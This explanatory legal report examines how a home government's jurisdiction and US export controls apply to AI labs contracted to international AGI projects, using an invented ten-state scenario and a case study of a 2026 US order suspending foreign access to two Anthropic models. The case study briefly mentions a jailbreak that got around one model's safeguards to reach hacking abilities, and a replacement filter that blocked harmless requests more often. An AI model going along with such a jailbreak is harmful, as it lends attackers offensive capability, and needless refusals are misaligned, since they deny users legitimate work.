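# Home-State Jurisdiction over National Firms Contracted to an International Technology Project

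## Why would a company working for an international project still answer to its own government?

Home-state jurisdiction is a government's legal authority over its own nationals and over companies incorporated and headquartered on its territory. For most companies it is routine. A Delaware corporation with offices in San Francisco pays US taxes and follows US labor law and export rules, whoever its customers are.

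Researchers have proposed that several states jointly build advanced AI. Because a few private companies employ many of the people who know how to do this, some of these proposals have the states hire one of those companies. The company would then have a contractual obligation to the project and a legal obligation to obey its own government, and these obligations might conflict.

When an international project hires a company, the contract changes who pays the company and what it has promised to do. The company is still incorporated in the same country, its officers still live where they did before, and the same courts can still fine it. If the project's demands conflict with those of the company's home government, the government therefore starts with much more leverage.

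Governments can staff a joint project in two ways, which differ considerably in how much they expose it to national jurisdiction. In one, a *client* (the project, acting for its member governments) hires a *contractor lab*, a private AI company that remains a company of its *home state*. In the other, an *international organization*, a body that states create by treaty and that has its own legal personality, employs the researchers itself, much as the European physics laboratory CERN employs the engineers who run its accelerators. Treaties usually shield such an organization from national courts to some degree and give its staff *functional immunity*, which protects them from legal process only for acts done in an official capacity. Either way, the project also has a *host state*, where its seat or its computers are located. A real project could combine both arrangements, with its own staff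 guarding the machines and a contractor training the models.

### Who has proposed joint AI projects

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a version of the first arrangement, modeled on Intelsat, the treaty organization that built a global satellite network. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.) Nine founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would contract the development work out to one or more companies, and the project would own the resulting models. MacAskill's examples are Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both US companies, and Google DeepMind, the London-based subsidiary of a third US company.

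The United States would hold 52% of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, including the choice of lab and the release of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that, with the model's architecture, make up a working AI model), would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other members could therefore pass nothing without US support, so the US government would rarely need its powers as a home state to block a decision. Those powers would matter more if it wanted a model deployed but could not get two-thirds of the votes.

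MacAskill worries about a version of this, in which the United States takes full control of the data centers once AGI exists. To guard against it, Forethought's plan puts half the computing power outside the United States, gives the leadership of every founding member access to kill switches, and, if the engineering allows, splits the encrypted weights so that unlocking them takes at least two-thirds of the founders. These are sensible precautions against seizure, but they only let the partners turn something off or keep it locked. They would not let the partners make a US company keep working after its own government told it to stop.

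Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western AI companies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He models it on the F-35 fighter program, in which Lockheed Martin is the lead contractor and the allies sit in three tiers that reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft. The AI partnership would at first work with existing labs instead of competing with them, and might later absorb their largest training runs. Belfield thinks voting among members is unlikely. The US government would notify and consult the others, then decide. US security agencies would guard the computing clusters, which would be in the United States.

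Under this design, home-state control is nearly a condition of US participation. The allies keep what Belfield calls "voice" and "exit", meaning they can bargain before joining, complain afterwards and leave. They also have things the United States needs, such as Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories, which in principle they could take to a project of their own. Belfield regards that as very much a second-best option for them. Even so, the allies' leverage is a reason to distinguish a home government's legal power from its willingness to use it. The government may have every right to overrule a joint project but decide not to because the dispute would do too much damage.

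A third proposal, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), would have one or more companies, rather than a joint government project, develop AGI and would invite foreign investors, including governments, to buy shares. Bostrom states that such a company would remain subject to the law of the country where it is domiciled. If that is the United States, the government could forbid it to deploy a product, halt the development of more advanced models until they met safety standards, and insist on vetting its technical staff. Bostrom points to the control the US government already has over defense contractors, in which it usually owns no shares. It issues their security clearances, limits what they may share with foreign nationals, places its own employees in their plants, can require them to fill its orders first, and can block foreign investors.

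Bostrom wants to prevent expropriation, with remedies similar to MacAskill's. Data centers and intellectual property would be spread over several countries, and several governments would hold remote shut-off keys, so that none could stop the machines alone. The home state would still regulate the company as usual, which Bostrom counts among the things that make the scheme workable. Bostrom also sees a security risk in a "CERN for AGI". If it drew staff from all over the world, perhaps working under diplomatic protections, it would be hard to stop them from stealing code or models. This makes it harder to rely on immunity to solve the problem, because the legal protections that keep a government from interfering also hinder its counterintelligence work.

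### Whether any such project exists

As of early December 2026, no group of governments was publicly known to have hired a frontier lab to build advanced AI for them. The closest example is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on December 2. The French presidency's press release, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes a non-profit research lab starting with more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, and the participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of GPU time a year from public computers. Work should begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

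The founders want to build a lab rather than hire one, so EFAI is closer to the second arrangement, though it would not be a treaty organization. They plan to set it up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that EU law provides for projects shared by several member states, but have not yet done so. The United States is not a founder, but one of the project's private partners is AMD, a chip designer whose home state is the United States.

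CERN may soon provide a small example of the first arrangement. In October 2026 it signed a statement of intent with the French AI company Mistral to build a "Large Physics Model" from billions of simulated particle collisions (Constantin 2026, *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*). An international organization would then be working with a national AI company whose home state, France, is also one of the organization's two host states. France and CERN are unlikely to come into conflict over a physics model.

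Governments have shown more interest in supervising AI together than in building it together. Twenty-one countries and the European Commission issued a statement in September 2026 that called for mandatory testing before release and raised the possibility of a new international oversight body. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

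### An invented example

Since there is no real case to follow, an invented one will have to serve. Ten states, including the United States, found a joint AI project. It has its seat in Switzerland and a data center in Norway. It hires a US-incorporated lab with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 300 are *foreign persons*. Under the US export rules, that means people who are not US citizens, permanent residents or protected individuals such as refugees. (The term also covers foreign companies and other foreign entities.)

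The lab trains a new model. Nine of the ten members want the lab to transfer the weights, and the know-how for running them, to the project's own engineers, but the US government objects.

The United States now has two separate roles, as a member of the project and as the home state of the lab. Suppose the founding treaty lets the other nine members outvote it on project decisions. It still has jurisdiction over the lab as its home state, and it can use that authority without a vote of the members.

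### On what grounds a state claims authority

International law allows a government to regulate a person or thing only if the government has a recognized link to it. Four such links matter here.

Territory is the oldest and least disputed basis for jurisdiction. A state has authority over what happens within its borders, whoever does it, so Norway can apply its electricity, planning and criminal law to a data center on its soil even if every engineer is American.

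A state may regulate its own citizens while they live in another country, so American law can still apply to an American engineer who moves to Oslo. Norway, as the host state, also has authority over the engineer, and international law does not guarantee that the two sets of rules will agree.

A company has something like a nationality, usually based on where it is incorporated and sometimes also on where its managers run it. It keeps that nationality when it changes customers, gains a foreign shareholder, or opens an office in another country. It can try to reincorporate elsewhere, but that is a large and visible step, and its government may object.

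The last link, and the one other governments dispute most, is the origin of the goods. The United States claims authority over American goods, software and technology even after they have left the country and changed hands, so in its view a US-origin machine in Norway is still subject to some American law. It bases this claim on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), its rules on exports with both civil and military uses.

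In the invented example the links fall very unevenly:

| State | Ground | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Incorporation | The lab, including its work in Norway |
| United States | Territory | The lab's US offices, bank accounts and staff |
| United States | Nationality | The lab's American employees, at home or abroad |
| United States | Origin of goods | US-origin hardware, software and technology in the data center |
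| Norway | Territory | The data center and the people who work in it |
| Switzerland | Territory | The project's seat, less any immunity that Switzerland has granted |
| Home countries of the 300 foreign persons | Nationality | Those employees, as individuals |

Several of the nine members that want the transfer may not appear in the table. They have a contract with the lab but no jurisdiction over it.

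### Making a rule and enforcing it

Lawyers distinguish the power to make rules (prescriptive jurisdiction) from the power to enforce them (enforcement jurisdiction), since a claim of authority is useful only if the government can act on it. A state's rules can apply well beyond its borders, but its power to enforce them is mostly limited to its own territory, because it may not send police into another country or seize property there without that country's consent.

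The US government could issue a rule that covers the data center in Norway, but it could not send US marshals to shut it down. This limit often prevents the US from enforcing its rules against foreign companies. If Washington ordered a Norwegian power company to cut off the electricity, and that company had no American assets or business to lose, the US could do little to make it comply.

The lab is a much easier target. Its directors live in the United States, where prosecutors can charge them. Its main offices are also there, its money is in American banks, and most of its staff want to stay in the country. The government would hardly need force. It sends the order to the company's lawyers, the lawyers explain the penalties to the executives, and the executives tell their staff to stop the transfer. This can happen quickly, as it did in June 2026, when a US order took two of Anthropic's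 models offline.

Norway also has enforcement power over the building. If its own law allowed, it could send police to seize the machines, and the nine members might obtain the weights if the machines held a readable copy. Bostrom lists this kind of seizure as a last resort for governments that host an AI company's data centers. It would be a drastic step against an ally, and it would yield only what was already in the building. The know-how that the nine also wanted is mostly in the heads of 1,000 people who work for a company that must obey the order.

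The nine could sue the lab for breach of contract and might win damages, although contracts of this kind often excuse a party whose government has forbidden it to perform. But damages would be poor compensation, because the whole purpose of the project was to have the model.

### Why the project's immunity does not cover the lab

The ten states may give their project full legal personality and generous immunities, but by default the lab does not share in them, even though it works only for the project.

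States agree to this kind of immunity as an exception to their own legal powers, through a treaty, an agreement with the host state or a national statute. These texts specify who is immune, typically the organization itself, its officials and the representatives of its members. A company that sells services to the organization is none of these. Similarly, a caterer that supplies an embassy does not gain diplomatic immunity, so the tax office can still audit it.

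The project also cannot fix this in its contract with the lab, because the US government is not a party to that contract and two parties cannot take away a third party's powers by agreement. The lab could promise in writing to ignore every American order, but an American court would be most unlikely to accept the promise as a defense. Even if the United States joins the project, it keeps its powers over the lab as its home state unless the treaty includes a duty to leave the contractor alone.

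The ten states could write such a duty into the treaty, or extend some of the project's immunities to its contractors by name. The protection would come from the home state's consent, which it would have to give before any dispute began.

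## Does giving the client the lab's technology count as an export?

In the invented example, the US government wants to stop the lab from giving a model's weights and know-how to the project's own engineers. Its most obvious tool is the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the EAR, asks in turn whether the EAR cover the item, whether the planned act is an export or something the rules treat as one, whether it needs a license, and, if so, whether an exception applies.

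For this handover, the answer to the first two questions is almost certainly yes. On the third, the lab would probably not need a license to send a model to Norway in early December 2026, because BIS had just removed the only control written for model weights. But BIS can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, so the lab is free to make the transfer only until the government objects. In this example, the government has already objected.

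### Whether the EAR cover the model

BIS describes anything within its jurisdiction as "subject to the EAR." Under its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, that means everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made products that contain American content or depend on American technology for their production. A model the lab trained in California falls within BIS's jurisdiction, and so does a copy of it in Norway.

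The EAR less clearly covers a model that the lab trained from scratch in Norway. Foreign-made software or technology generally comes under the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for a few heavily sanctioned destinations. Content is "controlled" if it would need a license for that destination, and BIS does not count technology or source code merely used to produce the foreign software. A model trained in Norway might therefore contain no controlled US content. The training code and methods would still be American if the lab had brought them from California, so the project might receive a model outside the EAR and still depend on BIS to allow the transfer of the code and methods.

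The EAR does not cover published software and information, or the results of fundamental research, which is roughly research that scientists do in order to publish it. A project that worked like CERN and published everything would therefore face few restrictions under the EAR, but these exclusions would not help a project that keeps its weights secret, as MacAskill's would.

### Which acts count as exports

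The definition of an export in 15 CFR 734.13 begins with "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". Uploading weights from California to Norway fits that definition. If the project then sent a copy to its seat in Switzerland, that would be a *reexport*, which section 734.14 defines as a shipment or transmission "from one foreign country to another foreign country". An *in-country transfer*, under section 734.16, is "a change in end use or end user" within a single foreign country. If the lab already kept a copy in its own account at the Norwegian data center and gave the project control of the account, that would be an in-country transfer, because the file would have a new end user even though it had not moved.

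The parties could not avoid export controls by meeting in Washington. If someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person who is in the United States, the EAR treat this as a *deemed export*. (Object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, does not count.) A conversation, an email or a look at a colleague's screen can be a release if it reveals technology or source code. BIS's definition of "foreign person" (15 CFR 772.1) covers individuals, foreign companies, and foreign governments with their agencies, and it also names international organizations. The statute behind the regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, uses the same wording, so BIS could not exclude international organizations from the term on its own.

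If the lab gave source code to the project's liaison office in Washington, the lab would be exporting it, even though the United States is a member of the project. BIS treats a deemed export as going to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. That rule works for an engineer but not for an organization of ten states, so BIS would have to decide which country's licensing rules to apply. The project could set up a US-incorporated subsidiary, which would not be a foreign person, but its foreign employees would be.

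The nine members might ask the lab for several different things, and the rules treat them differently:

| What the lab does | Recipient abroad | Foreign person in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over the weights | Export | Deemed export if weights are "technology", which is unsettled |
| Shares source code or know-how | Export | Deemed export |
| Lets foreign colleagues work on the model | Export, or deemed reexport, once they see code or learn methods | Deemed export once they see code or learn methods |
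| Lets people query the model remotely | Not an export under BIS's published opinions, but Commerce took the opposite view in June 2026 | The same disagreement |

Weights don't fit these categories well. In the EAR, source code is what a programming system turns into object code, which a machine can run. Weights aren't written like source code or compiled like object code. When BIS controlled them by name in 2025, it listed them as technology, but that entry no longer exists. The uncertainty matters mainly for handovers inside the United States, because sending weights abroad is an export whichever category they belong to.

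Know-how is a clearer case. BIS defines technology as "information necessary for" activities such as the development, production or use of an item, and the information can be intangible. Software is an item, so the lab's knowledge of how to train and run the model should qualify. An engineer in San Francisco who explains it to the project's staff on a video call is exporting it, even without sending a file.

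In MacAskill's plan, the founding members hold parts of a key to encrypted weights. Under section 734.18, storing unclassified software or technology abroad is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it, no third party has the means to decrypt it, and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. The lab could therefore keep an encrypted copy in Norway without a license. Unlocking it for the partners could require one, because under section 734.19, anyone who passes on a password or key, knowing that this will release the contents without a required authorization, needs the same authorization as for the contents themselves. This rule would not stop the lab from giving every member a kill switch, which releases nothing, so export law would make it easier for the partners to get the power to stop the model than the power to run it.

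### Remote access

Suppose the lab keeps the weights in California and lets the project's staff in Switzerland send queries. For years BIS held that this kind of access was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the position to January 2009, when BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. It similarly advised that letting foreign users run software remotely on a US server was not an export, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists three such opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. They were still on BIS's website in June 2026, and companies had relied on them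 widely.

That month Commerce took a different position in a letter to Anthropic, treating access through an API (the interface that lets other programs use a model) as a controlled release. Mayer Brown argues that this breaks with the earlier opinions and points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill Congress had not passed by June 30, 2026. The bill would authorize BIS to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR, and the argument is that it would be unnecessary if BIS already had this power. This is a reasonable inference, but legislators also write bills to settle doubts about powers that an agency already claims.

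In November 2026 BIS regulated one kind of remote access, but it did not settle whether remote access in general counts as an export. The rule restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop people from getting around chip controls by renting computers in third countries. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the older opinions but does not fully overturn them. The rule does not affect a researcher in Switzerland who sends questions to a model in California.

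Remote access is the least likely of the four acts to need a license, and it might be enough for a project that only wanted answers from the model. But the weights stay with the lab, which could close the project's accounts the day an order arrived.

### The control on model weights, 2025–2026

BIS first controlled model weights by name in the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the rule took effect on January 13, 2025, with most compliance due from May 15. It required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. The weights received their own entry on BIS's Commerce Control List, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes the entry as covering closed-weight models (those whose developers have not published the weights)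 trained with more than 10^26 computational operations.

The control would have covered much of what a joint project might do. BIS extended it to weights produced outside the United States on advanced chips subject to the EAR, regardless of destination, and included later fine-tuned versions. The lab could not have escaped it by training in Norway, at least on the chips a frontier project would want. BIS also gave US cloud companies a new warning sign to look for: a US subsidiary of a foreign entity that asks for help training an advanced model and wants the weights afterwards. A project that hired an American lab through a US subsidiary would look much like this.

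BIS never enforced the control. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce issued a press release saying it planned to rescind and replace the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Some accounts date the repeal to that month, including the headline of Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, but the article itself reports only that the head of BIS had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. The regulations as published by BIS still contained the 4E091 provisions on August 17, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19, 2026, removed 4E091 and most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

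For eighteen months, a lab that sent covered weights to a foreign client without the required authorization would have been breaking a rule that was still on the books, relying on the government's statement that it would not enforce the rule. Such a statement might be enough for an ordinary sale, but it is a poor basis for a project that expects to disagree with the same government.

### What can still require a license

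The control list now has no entry that names model weights. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99, and most can be exported without a license unless the destination is under embargo or the rules restrict the recipient or the intended use. Some models could still fall under another entry. For example, the controls on intrusion tools might apply to a model specially designed to break into computers.

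BIS can also bring weights back under control, for example by placing them in 0Y521, a holding category for items while it decides on their permanent classification. Mayer Brown suggests this for AI models, since a published control with technical thresholds would at least let every developer know what worries the government.

An *is-informed letter* is faster. It is a notice telling one company that it now needs a license for named exports. Commerce cited two legal grounds in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic:

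- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license for specific exports if it sees an unacceptable risk that the items will end up with military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

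Mayer Brown find several weaknesses in this. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR defines technology as information for making or using some other item, and the letter did not identify one. The definition includes the word "models", but has done so since at least 1996, when nobody had AI models like these in mind. A rule about military intelligence in particular countries is also an odd basis for a license requirement that covers every foreign person. But they accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing a risk.

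In the example, sending weights to Norway is an export under the plain words of the definition, so the government would avoid the argument about remote access. The know-how is also much easier to classify as technology than a model is. The risk of diversion would be harder to show, because the recipients are allies rather than Chinese or Russian agencies. The government could answer that the weights would be easier to steal, because more people would have access to them under security that it did not control.

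A court might eventually agree with the lab, but I don't expect the lab to test this by making the transfer first, because violating the EAR can be a crime.

Under section 734.12, a foreign order would not excuse the lab from complying with the EAR either, and complying with the EAR would not excuse it from its duties under foreign law. If Norway ordered the lab to hand over the weights and BIS refused a license, the lab would break one country's law whatever it did.

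### The exception for governments and international organizations

A license exception is a standing permission for certain exports that would otherwise need a license. License Exception GOV, at 15 CFR 740.11, might apply to a joint project. Its full text is in *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* on eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

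The most useful part of the exception covers "cooperating governments". These are the governments of Singapore, Taiwan and the countries in the EAR's Country Group A:1, most of which are US allies and partners. Their agencies can receive most items for official use on the territory of any cooperating government. A civil organization of states, such as the European Space Agency, also qualifies, but only if every member is a cooperating government. The United Nations and the World Bank do not qualify. The project could lose the exception for everyone if it admitted a single government from outside the list. The exception also names NATO agencies, but the project in the example would not be one.

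This part of the exception does not cover certain encryption items, anything on the EAR's Very Sensitive List, or "cybersecurity items". If BIS classified a model as a cybersecurity item because of what it could do to other people's software, the project could not rely on the exception for it.

Another part covers US government programs with international organizations. A company can export for such a program if the program's agreement is in force, the company has a contract with a US agency, and the head of that agency or a delegate has authorized the exports in writing, specifying the items, the recipients and any restrictions. This might suit a project that the US government supported, but it would not help in a dispute with that government, which could withhold the authorization.

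BIS has also named a few international bodies in the exception, but their provisions are narrow. The International Atomic Energy Agency can receive goods and software for nuclear safeguards at its headquarters in Vienna or its offices in Toronto and Tokyo. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can receive some technology for its inspections. For the International Space Station, a joint project in which the United States is a leading partner, this provision covers only one class of hardware, and only when a launch site needs it within 45 days. The member states could ask for a broader clause naming the AI project, which would remove the need for individual licenses in ordinary times. But BIS could amend the clause later, because it would be a US regulation, not a promise to the other members.

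### When the arms rules would apply

The State Department, rather than BIS, controls weapons and related technical data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Items the department controls exclusively are not subject to the EAR. A general-purpose model should not come under ITAR merely because soldiers also use it. But ITAR would probably apply if the lab adapted the model for a weapon on the US Munitions List, or gave the project technical data directly related to such a weapon.

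ITAR's rules are stricter, and companies usually need the State Department's approval even for exports to allies. An international organization's status doesn't help it here either, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) counts international organizations as foreign persons under ITAR. These rules are most likely to apply to a partnership like Belfield's, which is modeled on the F-35 fighter program and might well do military work.

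### The lab's 300 foreign employees

A French engineer with a green card is not one of the lab's 300 foreign persons, so he or she can read the source code as freely as an American. For the 300, BIS goes by the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it would treat someone born in China who later became a Canadian citizen as Canadian.

Each time one of the 300 reads controlled source code or learns a controlled method in the San Francisco office, the lab makes a deemed export to that person's country. The lab needs a license for this only if it would need one to send the same material to that country. Suppose 170 of the 300 are citizens of the other nine member states, 90 come from other countries on good terms with the United States, and 40 are Chinese citizens.

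If the model is subject to no control beyond the EAR99 default, the lab would probably not need a license for any of them, unless their work also involved controlled chip technology or they or their employers were on a restricted list. If BIS introduced a control that required licenses only for China, the lab would need licenses for the 40. If it sent a letter covering every foreign person, as Commerce did to Anthropic, the lab would need licenses for all 300, including the 170 whose own governments are partners in the project.

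In that last case the lab would have to keep 30% of its technical staff away from the code, the design meetings and probably much of its internal chat until BIS approved them. The work would slow down even before anyone tried to give the client anything. BIS could also license all 170 but refuse the project, or license only some of them, so it would have some say over which partners' citizens worked on the partners' own model.

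The project may also need permission to share the lab's technology with its own engineers in Norway and Switzerland. If BIS licenses the lab to share source code with the project in Norway, and the project then shows it to a Japanese employee there, that is ordinarily a *deemed reexport* to Japan. Section 734.20 removes the need for separate permission in many such cases, provided that the project itself is allowed to have the code. The project can then share the code with permanent and regular employees who are citizens only of countries in Country Group A:5, a list of close US partners, if it does so in one of those countries or in the United States.

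For employees from elsewhere, the project needs safeguards against diversion and must meet one of several further conditions. One is a security clearance from the host government. Another is to screen employees for ties to arms-embargoed countries, have them sign non-disclosure agreements, keep the screening records for at least five years, and give them to BIS on request for law enforcement. International organizations usually insist on the *inviolability of their archives*, the rule that states may not search, seize or demand their documents. But to use the screening option, the project would have to agree in advance to let one member's export agency see part of its personnel files.

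## What happened when the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to let any foreign person use its two newest models. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers. Commerce dropped the requirement 18 days later, after Anthropic had changed its safeguards and made several commitments to the government.

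The United States had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The episode is the best evidence of what a frontier lab does when its home government orders it to cut off foreign users, although Anthropic was serving commercial customers rather than an international project.

### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. The company offered Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a few partners that use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then reported a *jailbreak* of Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. The government feared that attackers could use the jailbreak to access the model's hacking abilities.

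Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded with an is-informed letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story that News Times (2026) reprinted.

The license requirement applied to exports, reexports, transfers within a foreign country and deemed exports, so there was no obvious way around it. It covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic.

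Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it could not apply the order to foreigners alone. It disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, the company objected to the order but said it was complying.

Friendly governments also lost access. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was still evaluating the two systems when they went offline, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos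 5 shutdown* (2026). By June 15 Downing Street was lobbying the White House for a British exemption, according to Ingham's *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (2026). The Commerce Department's first exemption, eleven days later, went to American institutions.

### What the two sides said about the risk

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and what happened before the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, summarizes the government's version as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides demonstrated the jailbreak, the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. In his account, the company put its consumer product ahead of safety, and the administration reluctantly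 used export controls as a last resort.

Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak technique, which turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. It later reported that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, could find the same flaws. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks as a general rule would stop nearly all new releases, since no developer can yet make a model that nobody can jailbreak.

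The company said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence, but that this order did not meet that standard.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary who runs BIS, defended the procedure at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS does not need their formal approval for an is-informed letter. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order, and said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, assesses the risks of models.

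Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is a little hard to reconcile with an emergency, although strong safeguards can still have a flaw.

For an international project, the lack of a review may matter more than the argument about the jailbreak, because Commerce did not have to consult the State Department, the part of the US government most likely to represent the interests of treaty partners.

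### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue. On June 26, Lutnick sent the company another letter, quoted in Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees could now use Mythos 5 without a license. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

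Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list contained more than 100 US companies and government agencies. Other governments still did not know when they would get access, and European officials were frustrated at how much now depended on Washington. Semafor adds that the US government had worried about Anthropic giving Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. A ten-state project would have many such companies among its suppliers and users, and US doubts about one of them could delay access for the rest.

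For four days after the June 26 letter, Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, because Lutnick had left the restrictions on Fable in place.

Before that, the order had barred them from both models for two weeks. Rozenshtein pointed out at the time that such a control could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. In the invented example, it would take 300 of the lab's 1,000 technical staff off the model, or 3,000 working days over the ten weekdays from June 15 to June 26. Anthropic's employees could still work on its other models, but a contractor lab might be building only one.

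On June 30 Commerce lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had already trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless requests more often. Under Lutnick's terms, as reported in The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic would tell the government about malicious activity, search for security risks and deal with them, and work on standards for later models.

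Anthropic published a longer set of commitments:

- It would give designated US government partners expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and assign its own technical staff to help test them.
- It would tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It would set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.
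- It would work with the government and other companies toward a common, voluntary security standard.

A contractor lab could not freely make all of these promises. If the model belonged to ten governments, giving one of them early access would disadvantage the other nine, and the project might have paid for the computing power. The lab would have to ask its client's permission, break its contract or reject its home government's terms, and it would have to decide while its main product was switched off.

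The government also kept some influence after lifting the controls. According to the June 30 announcement, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more American and international partners.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick relied on 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which covers emerging technologies, and 15 CFR 744.22(b), which covers military intelligence. Neither provision settles whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question into its model.

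Rozenshtein, writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but his answer depends on what Commerce was controlling. The model's weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees but not ordinary users. The model's answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to make or use something the EAR already cover, such as software for cyberattacks.

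Access to the running model is much harder to bring under export controls, given BIS's earlier position on remote access. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to defend a ban on all access as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. A deemed export requires a "release". BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access is not one either, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable users send prompts and get answers, but never see the weights, architecture or code. The essay concludes that if this is not a release, Commerce had no authority to keep foreign nationals inside the United States from using the models.

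The government would probably cite *distillation*, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign labs such as DeepSeek do this to its models. The essay counters that the EAR exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can work backward from it to source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release.

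This argument is well supported by the text of the rules but less convincing on the facts, since the essay describes recovering source code as difficult and inefficient, while the labs say distillation is already happening. Still, very few of Fable's users were distilling it, and the order covered every foreign user.

The essay also doubts that Commerce could rely on the model's answers instead. Lutnick named the two models, not any type of answer, and answers that don't exist yet are at most something a user could potentially obtain. The essay's suggestion that Anthropic might have used the EAR's exclusion for widely disseminated software seems weaker, because by its own account users never receive the software.

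Sanctions law might not have served the government any better. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia, but Congress has barred it from using its sanctions powers against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. A new statute would be simpler. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would settle much of this argument if it became law.

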